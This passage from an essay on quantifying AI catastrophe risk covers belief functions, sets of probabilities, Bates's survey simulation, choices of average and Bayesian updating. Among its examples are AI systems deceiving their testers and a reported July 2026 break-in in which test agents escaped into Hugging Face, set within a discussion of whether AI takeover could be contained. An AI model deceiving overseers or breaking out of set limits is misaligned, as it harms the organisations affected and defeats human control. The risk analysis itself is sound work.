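To convert a triplet back into observations, r is 2b/u and s is 2d/u. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] therefore represents about 0.002 observations in favour and 0.006 against. With a base rate of 25%, it becomes roughly Beta(0.5, 1.5), which has a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. One further event would raise the mean to 50%, and one non-event would lower it to 17%. The triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] represents infinitely many observations and puts all the weight on 25%, so no finite amount of evidence would move it.

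Jøsang calls opinions with no uncertainty "dogmatic" and says that in practice the amount of evidence is never infinite. He adds that an ordinary probability shouldn't count as dogmatic just because it has no place to record uncertainty. Hardly anyone who says "25%" about AI can mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], which is 0.25 belief, 0.75 disbelief and no uncertainty.

When ignorance is high, the base rate strongly affects the probability. With a base rate of 50%, the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives a probability of 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.996, or about 50%. Jøsang's formula agrees with Lohn's only if the base rate equals C / (C + N). Lohn describes ignorance as effectively a 50% prior, but on that assumption his second expert should say about 50%, not 25%.

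Jøsang's default gives each possible outcome the same base rate, which would be 50% for doom if the outcomes were doom and no doom. If they were extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither, doom would get 67%. Jøsang doesn't recommend the default where better information exists. A doctor who hasn't yet examined a patient, for example, can look up how common an infection is instead of assuming a 50% chance. For an event that can happen only once, he says, the analyst often has to rely on intuition or on an analysis of the event itself. Choosing the prior is as hard for a triplet as for a hierarchical model.

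Once someone has chosen a base rate, every triplet with some ignorance matches exactly one beta distribution, so the triplet adds no new mathematics, but it keeps the evidence separate from the prior. Beta(2.5, 7.5) could mean two observations for and six against with a base rate of 25%, or one for and seven against with a base rate of 75%. A government consulting ten experts could use this distinction to combine their evidence without counting their priors ten times.

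### Pearl's objections and Lohn's limitations

Pearl (1990) raised a more basic objection in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*. He interpreted Belief in a claim as the probability that the evidence proves it, which can be very different from the probability that it is true. Someone repairing a circuit normally wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely it is that the evidence rules out every other explanation.

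He illustrated the difference with a sandwich. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter has no idea and will toss a coin. Paul thinks he has a 50% chance of winning, but his Belief in winning is zero, because neither result of the toss would guarantee a win while the filling is unknown. If he learns the filling, his Belief rises to 0.5, whether it is ham or turkey, because one result of the toss would then guarantee a win. Someone who acted on Belief might pay to find out the filling, even though both answers would have the same effect.

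Belief also handles conditional estimates badly, which is a serious drawback when forecasting scenario by scenario. Pearl considered a claim that holds with certainty 0.9 if some condition is true and 0.7 if it is false. The overall figure should be between 0.7 and 0.9, but the usual way of writing such rules in evidence theory gives 0.63, because proving the claim requires both rules to hold. For a forecaster who put the risk of doom at 20% if AI arrives early and 8% if it arrives late, the same method would give a Belief in doom of 1.6%.

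The gap between Belief and Plausibility also does not always measure ignorance. In a puzzle that Pearl used, one of three prisoners is guilty, and each is equally likely to be guilty. A jailer then names the second prisoner as innocent. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would have chosen. The probability that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives 1/2 for both Belief and Plausibility, so the gap between them is zero even though nobody has learned how the jailer chooses.

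Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that belief functions "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Pearl added that the available methods for combining evidence can't use this richness, and that simpler methods based on likelihoods compete with them. But he thought belief functions might help to translate what people say. Someone who says they are "only 20% sure" of a claim usually means to make the listener more confident of it. Pearl translated support of strength p into a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − p). For experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, the ratios are 1.18 and 1.25, and their product is 1.47. Someone who started with a p(doom) of 10% should then move to 14%, so it would be a mistake to read the combined Belief of 0.32 as a p(doom) of 32%.

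Shafer (1992) defended evidence theory and used the partially reliable witness as one of its main examples. The theory works well there because the witness either settles the question or tells us nothing. Evidence about AI is rarely like that. A failed alignment experiment, for example, makes doom somewhat more probable but doesn't prove it.

Lohn acknowledges some of these problems. He calls the existence of several combination rules an important shortcoming, because they can give varied and sometimes paradoxical results. He also accepts that triplets, like probabilities, put numbers on the unknowable, and that they may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had more practice using. But judging an expert's reliability may be easier than judging the expert's claim. Lohn aims mainly for clearer communication rather than greater accuracy, and his two extra questions would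 be useful even to an official who never combined triplets.

### Sets of probabilities

Another approach keeps the ordinary rules of probability but lets a person hold many probabilities at once. The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce are among its best-known defenders. Joyce compares the person's mind to a committee whose members each have precise credences, and the person firmly believes only what all the members agree on. Walley explains the lowest and highest probabilities as prices. If they are 5% and 16%, the person will pay up to 5p for a ticket that returns £1 if the event happens, and will sell one for 16p or more, but needn't trade at any price in between.

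Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) opposes this view but offers a good example of its appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. For the probability that the next object is toothpaste, a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest than any one number. P(doom) is more like this bag than like a coin. A uniform distribution from 10% to 80% wouldn't express the same attitude, because its mean is 45% and its holder would bet exactly like someone who was sure the probability was 45%.

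The example of the low-risk and high-risk worlds, with risks of 2% and 30%, shows how a set of probabilities works. The high-risk world had a weight of 30%. Suppose instead that the evidence only narrows that weight to between 10% and 50%. The total risk is then between 4.8% and 16%.

The set contains more information than those two limits. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk in the high-risk world, bringing the total risk to between 3.3% and 8.5%. The new range overlaps the original one, so someone who saw only the ranges couldn't be sure that the measure helps. But it lowers the risk for every weight in the set, so the whole committee would agree that it helps.

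### Evidence that widens the range

In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993), Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied how updating such sets can widen a person's range for an event whatever the evidence turns out to be. They called this dilation.

New evidence could easily turn a precise p(doom) into a range, whatever the evidence shows. Suppose someone has a credence of exactly 10% in doom and exactly 50% in a new safety test raising an alarm, but has no idea how the two are related. If the alarm would sound in every future that ends in doom, the risk after an alarm is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. If it would sound in none of them, the risk after an alarm is 0%. The person's range after an alarm is therefore 0% to 20%. By the same reasoning, the range is also 0% to 20% if there is no alarm, so the person knows before the test begins that either result will make their estimate less precise.

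Dilation can distort decisions. The precaution described earlier costs 12 units and prevents a loss of 100. Before the test, the expected loss is 10, so the precaution isn't worth buying. After the test, the expected loss could be as high as 20, so someone who plans for the worst case would buy the precaution. This person rejects it today but will want it tomorrow, whatever the test shows. Acting on Belief leads to the same problem in the sandwich example.

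A defender of sets can reply that the person doesn't know what the alarm means, and that sticking to 10% would amount to claiming that it means nothing. Some defenders give up the principle that free evidence is always worth having. Choosing the set more carefully won't solve the problem. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) observes that anyone who accepts that there are fair coins and insists on avoiding dilation can't have genuine ranges.

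### Choices that a set leaves open

With a risk between 4.8% and 16%, the expected loss from doom is between 4.8 and 16 units. Every member of the committee would buy a precaution that cost 4 and refuse one that cost 17, but they would disagree about one that cost 12. A common rule for sets permits any option that at least one member considers best, so the person may buy the precaution or refuse it. This result may accurately reflect what the evidence supports, but it gives a government no guidance on precautions in the middle of the range, where it is most likely to face arguments.

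Planning for the worst case always gives an answer, but that answer depends only on the top of the range. Lohn expects high Plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy. But any catastrophe that nobody has studied has a Plausibility close to 1, so a government that acted on Plausibility alone would spend the most on the dangers it knew least about.

Elga argues that open choices can cost people money. Suppose someone's range for a claim is 10% to 80%. They are offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. The first has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and the second between −$7.50 and $10, so the rule allows the person to refuse both. But taking both would guarantee a gain of $5. A defender could say that anyone who has refused the first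 bet must accept the second. The person's decision would then depend on a bet that is no longer available and has no effect on what the second one pays.

### Resilience as an alternative

Another reply is that people can admit how little they know while still giving a precise number. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving an exact estimate and saying how far it would be likely to move. His example is a credence of 0.37 that an hour's thought might raise or lower by a factor of two. He prefers this to "roughly 0.4", which loses information. A forecaster could similarly say that her p(doom) is 10.4%, but that five years of alignment research would probably take it to 2% or 30%. Her listeners would know the estimate was shaky and still have a number to act on.

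This seems better than an interval whenever useful evidence is likely to arrive. It works less well if nobody can learn anything important before superintelligence exists, because a resilient 10.4% could then rest on excellent evidence or on almost none. A forecaster with almost none could say so, but an advocate of sets of probabilities would object that she had no good reason to pick 10.4% over any other figure from 4.8% to 16%. The forecaster's best answer is that choices about precautions imply a number anyway. A government that cares only about expected losses acts as if the risk were at least 12% if it pays 12 units to prevent a loss of 100, and at most 12% if it refuses.

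## Does more uncertainty make the risk lower or higher?

Replacing a point estimate with a distribution can lower or raise the estimated risk. One calculation from 2022 started with survey answers that multiplied to 18.7% and ended at 1.6% after allowing for the uncertainty in them. In another kind of calculation, allowing for doubt about a one-in-a-thousand risk raises it to 7%. The arithmetic is sound in both cases, but the results are different kinds of average, and the first calculation also assumes that the steps towards catastrophe are independent.

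### Five thousand simulated worlds

The first calculation comes from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022). Bates wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for essays that could change its estimates. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if someone invents artificial general intelligence, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would make it change direction.

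Bates surveyed 42 readers of online communities that often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's premises into six questions, assuming that the AI would be invented and excluding catastrophes that people deliberately order an AI to cause. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%.

He then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each question, so one forecast might combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of takeover. He multiplied the six answers in each forecast. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more. The headline figure of 1.6% is their geometric mean of odds, calculated by averaging the logits and converting back to a probability. Bates treated each result as a possible world and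 concluded that we probably live in one where the risk of this kind of catastrophe is below 3%.

The results are lopsided because the six answers are multiplied together, so a high answer can't offset a very low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and the product stays at 1.3% even if the sixth answer is 100%. The product is high only when all six answers are high.

### The method's origin in the Fermi paradox

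Bates took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 why, with so many stars in the galaxy, nobody had seen any sign of aliens. The Drake equation estimates how many detectable civilisations the galaxy contains by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation remains detectable. People usually use a single best guess for each factor and get a large number, which makes the lack of any sign of aliens puzzling.

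Sandberg and colleagues used an invented example to show what this leaves out. Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at any one star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

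They then did the same with real estimates, repeatedly picking one published value at random for each factor and multiplying them. The resulting distribution had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, but also a 30% probability of an expected number below one. When they used their own judgment of the scientific uncertainty instead, the mean was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and the probability of an expected number below one rose to 52%, so seeing no sign of other civilisations would not be very surprising.

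Bates thought AI risk had the same features. Forecasters multiply several probabilities, some of which they are very unsure about, and one outcome is enormously different from the others.

### What happens to the mean

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the article on the MTAIR model, reproduced Bates's effect and then argued that it doesn't mean the risk is lower. As the modellers started with Carlsmith's 5% and gradually widened the distributions around all six of his probabilities, the median risk fell to about 0.75%. If this lower median meant the world was safer, research that reduced our uncertainty would make catastrophe more likely, which can't be right.

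Their explanation is a standard formula for the mean of a product:

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y).

Here E is the mean and cov(x, y) is the covariance, which is positive when x and y tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. If x and y are independent, the covariance is zero, so the mean of the product equals the product of the means, however uncertain x and y are. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the same result for six independent factors. Independent uncertainty therefore lowers the median but does not change the mean.

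A small example shows how. Suppose doom requires six steps, and the probability of each step is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.0, depending on facts that nobody knows yet. The mean for each step is 0.6. If the six are independent, the mean risk is

0.6⁶ = 0.047,

or 4.7%, exactly what it would be if every step were known to have a probability of 0.6. The median is only 0.8%, because the typical world has three steps at 0.2 and three at 1.0, and 0.2³ is 0.008. The mean is so much higher because of a few very dangerous worlds. About one world in nine has at most one step at 0.2, and those worlds contribute 3.4 of the 4.7 percentage points.

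The assumption of independence matters far more than the choice of 0.2 and 1.0. If the same unknown fact determines all six probabilities, the risk is 100% in half of the worlds and almost zero in the other half, so the mean risk is 50%. As with the common cause discussed earlier, a forecaster could get this answer by multiplying conditional probabilities, but those probabilities would have to rise from 60% for the first step to 87% for the second, 97% for the third, and more than 99% for each of the rest.

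MTAIR's mean risk fell very slightly as the modellers added uncertainty. They had held the median of each input fixed, and widening a distribution with a median of 95% lowers its mean because it has much more room to spread downwards than upwards. When they held the means fixed instead, the drift disappeared. The drift can be larger if the spreads are wider. With enormous spreads around fixed medians, the probability of each step would effectively be either 0 or 1, with equal chance, and the mean risk from six independent steps would be 1 in 64 whatever the original estimates were.

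### Why the Fermi case is different

The same mathematics mattered for the Fermi paradox because Sandberg and colleagues were estimating the chance that the galaxy is empty. That chance depends on how much of the distribution lies below one civilisation. As the MTAIR article explains, this is the lower tail, and more uncertainty makes it fatter. P(doom) is the mean of the distribution, which the added uncertainty does not change.

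Bates borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. If God tosses a coin to decide whether to create ten billion alien civilisations or none, the expected number is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. If the coin instead decides whether the risk of doom is 3% or 33%, the probability of doom before anyone sees the coin is 18%, so the mean of the two risks is meaningful.

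The chance of an empty galaxy is also an average. If the expected number of civilisations is N, that chance is about e⁻ᴺ, so the overall chance is the average of e⁻ᴺ across the possible values of N. Because e⁻ᴺ is not a straight line, this average can be very different from the value of e⁻ᴺ at the average N. In the example with nine factors, uncertainty leaves the expected number at 100 but raises the chance of an empty galaxy from almost nothing to 21%.

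P(doom) can behave in the same way when humanity faces many separate chances of doom, any one of which would be enough. The uncertain yearly risks discussed earlier are an example, since the risk over a century was lower than the average yearly rate implied. Similarly, if companies build hundreds of dangerous systems, and each has the same unknown chance of causing a catastrophe, uncertainty about that chance makes the total risk lower than its mean would imply. This reduction is real, but Bates found a different one. His model assumes that only one such AI is ever built, which he lists as a limitation.

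### Where the 18.7% went

If independent sampling doesn't change the mean, the mean of Bates's 5,000 results should have been 18.7%, but readers who checked the simulation reported a mean of 9.65%.

The formula still holds for ordinary means, but Bates got the 18.7% by multiplying a different kind of average. He explained to readers that his average for each step was also a geometric mean of odds, which gives great weight to answers close to 0% or 100%. For answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99%, the ordinary mean is 83%, but the geometric mean of odds is 99%. Since most of his respondents gave high answers to most of the questions, this raised the averages for the steps. When a reader asked him to multiply the ordinary means instead, he got 9.74%, almost exactly the simulated mean. He attributed the remaining difference to missing answers.

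Bates also worked out what each respondent's own six answers implied, without mixing them with anyone else's.

| | Each respondent's own six answers | Answers mixed between respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 17.3% | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Without any mixing, changing from the ordinary mean to the geometric mean of odds lowers the estimated risk from 17.3% to 2.3%, so most of the fall to 1.6% comes from the choice of average.

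The rest comes from correlation. Mixing the answers cuts the ordinary mean from 17.3% to 9.65%, because respondents pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others. The covariance term in the formula had added more than seven percentage points, which the simulation removed. Low answers also clustered. Ten respondents gave at least one probability below 10%, and five of them gave two or more. Bates called his method "incredibly brittle" to correlated parameters, but he thought the correlations in his data were too weak to overturn the result. He estimated that they might be lowering the answer by about half, which he considered tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude, but that is a large difference for anyone interested in the mean.

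Whether to keep the correlation depends on its cause. If some people give every step a high probability just because they are gloomy, mixing their answers with other people's could remove a bias. But they may be gloomy because they believe something that makes every step more likely, such as that AI will improve too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. Mixing would then produce forecasts that nobody holds and that may contradict themselves, with AI improving slowly in one answer and explosively in the next.

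Uncertainty can't explain another gap in the survey. Bates also asked for the overall risk directly, and the average answer was 23.2%, again as a geometric mean of odds. The same kind of average for respondents' own six-step products was 2.3%. Neither figure involves mixing, so the tenfold difference comes just from asking people for six probabilities instead of one. Some respondents probably gave one or two low answers without noticing that these implied a far lower total than they believed. This is another form of the worry about long chains of premises, and the geometric mean makes the problem worse by giving a few tiny products so much influence.

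### If safety needs all six steps

Whether Bates's effect lowers or raises the risk depends on whether the chain of steps leads to doom or to safety. In a safety version of the example, humanity survives only if all six steps happen, and each step is still equally likely to have a probability of 0.2 or 1.0. The first step might be that researchers find a way to align superintelligence, and the second that every company uses it. If the steps are independent, the mean chance of safety is 4.7%, so the mean risk is 95.3%, while the median risk is 99.2%. Someone who reported medians would say that uncertainty had raised the risk from 95.3% to 99.2%, but in the original example they would have said that it had lowered the risk from 4.7% to 0.8%.

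Correlation also has the opposite effect here. If one unknown fact sets all six probabilities, the risk falls from 95.3% to 50%.

These are different models of the world, and rewording one doesn't turn it into the other. A forecaster could restate Carlsmith's premises as six safeguards, any one of which would prevent catastrophe, and calculate the probability that all six fail. The median and mean would stay the same. They would change only if the forecaster claimed that humanity needs all six safeguards to work.

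The MTAIR article describes the case for each model. Nate Soares, a researcher who expects AI to cause a catastrophe by default, argues that many groups are building powerful AI and any one of them could cause a disaster, so a great deal has to go right to prevent one. Others reply that humanity has survived earlier dangers without ever having a complete plan. The choice between the models depends largely on how people would respond to early failures. If companies and governments would carry on as before unless forced to stop, survival probably does require a series of specific successes. If they could improvise in many ways, a model that requires particular successes will overestimate the risk.

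Even a little doubt about this can outweigh all the uncertainty about the individual steps. Suppose someone gives 90% to the model in which doom needs all six steps and 10% to the one in which safety does. The mean risk becomes

0.9 × 0.047 + 0.1 × 0.953 = 0.137,

or 13.7%, nearly three times the original 4.7%. The median remains at 0.8%. Bates's survey couldn't show this kind of doubt, because he had found only one published model with numbers for each step. He acknowledged that a proper study of structural uncertainty would need a separate essay.

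### The humble cosmologist

A distribution can also make a tiny risk look large. In *The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, a draft by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a journalist asks a cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a simulation and that its operators will switch it off. The cosmologist says he has no idea, but when pressed for numbers, he gives a 1% chance that the probability is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, another 1% that it is between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%. The newspaper then runs a headline that he predicts a 1 in 230 chance of doom.

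The journalist has calculated the mean correctly. A distribution that gives every order of magnitude the same weight is called log-uniform, and if it runs from a up to 1, its mean is

(1 − a) / ln(1/a),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the cosmologist this is 0.43%, though his median is 10⁻⁵⁰.

A less extreme range, from one in a million to 1, has a median of 0.1% but a mean of 7.2%. Someone who was certain of 0.1% and then admitted that it could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction would raise their p(doom) by a factor of 72. About nine tenths of the mean comes from the top sixth of the distribution, where the risk is between 10% and 100%.

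Adding uncertainty only at the bottom lowers the mean instead. If the range runs from one in a trillion to 1, the mean falls to 3.6%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the lower limit does. More uncertainty can therefore raise or lower the mean, depending on where the extra probability goes.

Titotal finds it absurd to act on the cosmologist's mean. Anyone who accepted a 0.43% risk of shutdown should switch on a machine that would certainly prevent it but had a 0.1% chance of destroying the universe, and titotal wouldn't. He worries that this reasoning favours dangers that nobody can disprove. Evidence has pushed the estimated risk from asteroids down to about one in a million this century, while a threat with no evidence either way keeps its 1% chance of being severe.

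Several readers replied that the cosmologist's distribution was at fault. He chose 10⁻¹⁰⁰ arbitrarily, and his answer depends heavily on it. Giving every order of magnitude equal weight is also a strong claim, because it makes a risk above 10% as likely as one in any other tenfold range. The Jeffreys prior, a more conventional way to express ignorance about a probability, has a mean of 50%, which he would surely reject as well.

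This reply seems right. Anyone who gives a 1% chance to a risk of at least 10% must accept an overall risk of at least 0.1%, whatever the other 99% looks like. If the cosmologist would refuse to use a machine with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and cares only about the universe surviving, he doesn't believe there is a 1% chance that the risk is that high. But very few people can tell whether they give such a possibility 1% or 0.001%, and the difference largely determines the mean. This is a serious problem for anyone who reports a p(doom), though it is no reason to report the median instead.

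### Pooling forecasts and averaging over worlds

The dispute over 1.6% and 9.65% is partly about two tasks that are easy to confuse. One is combining several people's forecasts into a single forecast. The other is working out one person's credence when they think the world could be one of several kinds.

When averaging over possible worlds, the law of total probability requires the ordinary mean, weighted by each world's probability. In Bates's results, about 5% of the worlds have a risk of 50% or more. If these are the probabilities of living in each kind of world, that group alone adds at least 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, so the total can't be 1.6%. In the game with an even chance of a 1% or a 49% probability of winning, the geometric mean of odds gives a 9% chance of winning, which makes the game look like a loss of $11 when its expected gain is $5.

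The choice of average is harder for forecasts. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give a claim 1% and 10%, and a listener who doesn't know which of them to trust. The ordinary mean gives 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The essay favours the ordinary mean. Supporters of the geometric mean point to comparisons on large sets of past forecasts in which it did better, and to the way it handles new evidence.

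Suppose both experts see evidence that is ten times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Their estimates rise to 9.2% and 52.6%, and pooling them with the geometric mean of odds gives 25%. Pooling the original forecasts first and then updating the 3.2% also gives 25%. With the ordinary mean, pooling first gives 37% and updating first gives 31%, so the answer seems to depend on the order.

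But the ordinary mean passes this test if the listener also updates the weights on the experts. The evidence was less surprising to the expert who said 10%, so that expert deserves more trust afterwards. That expert's weight rises from 50% to 64%, the other's falls from 50% to 36%, and the weighted mean of the updated forecasts is 37%. The two methods differ in whether the evidence changes how much we trust each expert. It should if one expert has the right model and the other has the wrong one. If both have useful but incomplete information, the case for the geometric mean is better.

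The difference is clearest when forecasts are extreme. Suppose one surveyor says that a holiday flat has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another says one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in three million, but hardly anyone would sleep there. The second surveyor may have misread the plans, and there is still a serious chance that the first is right, however small the second forecast is.

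The geometric mean also depends on how finely a forecaster divides doom into separate outcomes. Suppose one expert gives extinction 1% and permanent disempowerment 9%, while another gives them 9% and 1%. Each expert's total is 10%, and pooling the totals also gives 10%. But pooling the two outcomes separately gives 3.1% for each, or 6.1% in all. The ordinary mean gives 5% for each, or 10% in all. A forecaster can rescale the geometric means so that extinction, disempowerment and neither add up to 100%, but the result will still depend on how the outcomes were divided.

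Bates's data don't fit either task neatly. A survey of 42 people is a set of forecasts, which gives him some reason to use the geometric mean of odds. But he describes the simulated results as worlds we might live in, and for those he needs the ordinary mean. Readers suggested using both, by pooling the answers to each question with geometric means, putting a distribution around each pooled answer, and taking the ordinary mean of the final risk. This keeps the two tasks separate, but the result would still depend on how the steps are correlated.

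### Bates's defence

Bates told his critics that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds, and that either average could be defended. He mainly objected to relying on any single figure, and gave the example of a shop that couldn't sell its trousers because it had ordered them to fit the average number of legs per person, which is slightly less than two.

In a better example of his, an estate agent tells a buyer that a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The buyer then hears that an incompetent electrician wired some of the houses nearby, and that the yearly risk is 50% for a house the electrician wired and 1% for any other. The sensible response is to find out who wired the house. This repeats the argument about the value of information, which is sound but doesn't make the geometric mean a better guide, because a fair insurance premium still depends on the 10% until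 the buyer finds out.

He also defended the low figure, even though almost every respondent thought the risk was above 1.6%. Nearly everyone who wrote about the Drake equation had been too optimistic about aliens, and he thought both groups had made the same mistake, which was to give a single probability despite being unsure of it.

That would be a mistake only if they had reported something other than their credence. Someone who thinks a step's probability is equally likely to be 20% or 100% should answer 60%. That answer already accounts for the doubt, so the doubt is no further reason to lower it. Respondents who gave their most likely value, or the middle of a range, would need a correction. It would lower the answer of someone who gave 95% as the most likely value but thought the probability might be 30%, and raise the answer of someone who gave 5% but thought it might be 70%.

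Bates ran several tests of his result. When he varied Carlsmith's estimates by no more than 1%, the simulation gave almost the same answer as simple multiplication, as it should. In the main analysis, about half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, compared with 35% to 40% among the 14 self-described experts and in a version based on Carlsmith's reviewers. Merging some of the steps to leave four made very low risks less common but hardly changed the headline figure of 1.6%. These tests support his claim that the distribution is lopsided, which his critics mostly accepted. The headline figure was much less stable, rising to about 7% when the most extreme answers to each question were left out, as a reader had suggested.

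He advised funders to spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. He thought the best question to research was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower them, because respondents' answers to it did most to separate the dangerous simulated worlds from the safe ones. But a question separates the simulated worlds well when respondents disagree about it, and their disagreement may have little to do with how much research could reveal. If all 42 had answered 57% because none of them had any idea, the question would not have separated the simulated worlds at all.

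## How much should new evidence move the distribution?

To work out how much a piece of research could move p(doom), a forecaster has to estimate how probable each possible result would be if AI were very dangerous and if it weren't. Bayes' rule combines these estimates with the forecaster's current p(doom) to give an updated one for each result. This is simple with invented numbers, but with real events people disagree about nearly every input, and sometimes about whether an event should raise or lower p(doom).

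### One warning sign in two worlds

Take again the person who puts 70% on a low-risk world, where the risk of doom is 2%, and 30% on a high-risk world, where it is 30%. Suppose a certain warning sign, such as AI systems deceiving their testers, has a probability of 0.6 in the high-risk world and 0.2 in the low-risk one. The likelihood ratio is 3, so if the sign appears, the odds on the high-risk world rise from 3:7 to 9:7. Its weight is then 56.25%, and the mean risk is

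0.5625 × 0.30 + 0.4375 × 0.02 = 0.1775,

or about 17.8%. If the sign doesn't appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half. The weight on the high-risk world falls to 17.6% and the mean to 6.9%.

The overall probability of seeing the sign is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 32%. Averaging the two possible results gives

0.32 × 17.75% + 0.68 × 6.94% = 10.4%,

which is where the person started, as it must be for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule. The name for this is conservation of expected evidence. It means that anyone who would raise their p(doom) on seeing the sign has to lower it on not seeing it. The less probable result moves the estimate further. Here the sign adds 7.4 points and its absence subtracts 3.5.

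The median jumps further, from 2% to 30%, if the sign appears. But no number of warning signs could raise the mean above 30%, because this person gives no probability to any higher risk.

A distribution also lets a forecaster revise the estimate for one danger without changing the others. In an example from *The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, Harriet gives 5% to a model in which AI almost certainly kills everyone, 70% to a model with a 1% risk, and 25% to a model in which the risk is about one in a trillion. Her p(doom) is 5.7%. If she reads that safeguards against bioweapons are weak, she can raise the risk within the middle model and leave the other two unchanged. Doubling it to 2% would raise her total to 6.4%. This works only if the news was about equally probable under all three models. Otherwise, she also has to change the weights on the models.

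These calculations all assume that the warning sign doesn't change the risk within each world, but a warning can also prompt people to reduce the risk. If the sign unexpectedly led governments and companies to halve the risk in both worlds, the mean after seeing it would be 8.9%, lower than before it appeared.

Someone who already expected that reaction needs a different calculation, because the original 30% and 2% allow for it. If the reaction halves the risk compared with what it would have been without the sign, the mean rises to 12.5% when the sign appears and falls to 9.4% when it doesn't. If the reaction cuts the risk to a third, the mean falls to 9.7% when the sign appears, even though the sign is three times as probable in the high-risk world, and rises to 10.7% when it doesn't.

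### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later paused some of its training. How much the incident should move anyone's p(doom) depends on how likely it would have been in each world.

A pessimist might say that in a low-risk world, agents would respect the limits people set and companies would contain them properly. The pessimist might therefore put the probability of a serious break-in by mid-2026 at 0.8 in the high-risk world and 0.2 in the low-risk one, a ratio of 4. An optimist could reply that the agents were in a hacking test, and that capable software behind a weak barrier will sometimes get out whether or not alignment is hard. The optimist might accept the 0.8 but put the low-risk figure at 0.6, which reduces the ratio to 1.33.

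The table applies both sets of invented likelihoods to three people, who begin with 90%, 30% and 5% on the high-risk world.

| Person | p(doom) before | After, with the pessimist's likelihoods | After, with the optimist's likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 27.2% | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| Undecided | 10.4% | 19.7% | 12.2% |
| Optimist | 3.4% | 6.9% | 3.8% |

If the pessimist and the optimist each use their own likelihoods, both become more worried, but the gap between them grows from 23.8 points to 25.4. The incident can change the undecided person's estimate the most, and that estimate also depends the most on whose likelihoods they use.

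If the precautions taken after the incident cut the risk in both worlds by a quarter, the undecided person would end up at 14.8% with the pessimist's likelihoods and 9.1% with the optimist's. The whole episode would therefore raise their estimate in the first case and lower it in the second. The pessimist could object that a short pause in training does little to reduce the risk between now and 2100. A forecaster who had always expected companies to react to such incidents shouldn't count the reaction again. A weak response would itself be evidence that companies can't bring themselves to slow down.

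### Related incidents, hindsight and missing worlds

Suppose the warning sign with a ratio of 3 is a break-in at one company, and a second company then reports another. Multiplying by 3 again would raise the mean from 17.8% to 24.2%, but this is correct only if, in each world, one break-in doesn't make the other more likely. If both companies used the same faulty testing software, the second break-in was likely in either world once the first had happened. If its probabilities in the two worlds were 0.9 and 0.8, its ratio would be 1.125 and the mean would rise only to 18.6%. Similarly, after one article about an incident, nine more about the same incident should have almost no effect on the mean.

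Hindsight is harder to guard against. Someone alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in can easily convince themselves that it would almost never have happened in a safe world. One check is to ask what they would have concluded if nothing had happened. Under the pessimist's likelihoods, the absence of any serious break-in by mid-2026 has a likelihood ratio of one quarter, which would have lowered the undecided person's probability to 4.7%. A pessimist who would have dismissed that absence as meaningless can't justify the rise to 19.7%.

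The size of the update also depends on how people describe the evidence. The chance that these particular agents would attack this company in this week is tiny in every world, and nobody can estimate the ratio of two such numbers. "A serious break-in by mid-2026" is a better category, but people need to choose it before they know what happened. They should also remember that newspapers report break-ins but not tests in which nothing went wrong.

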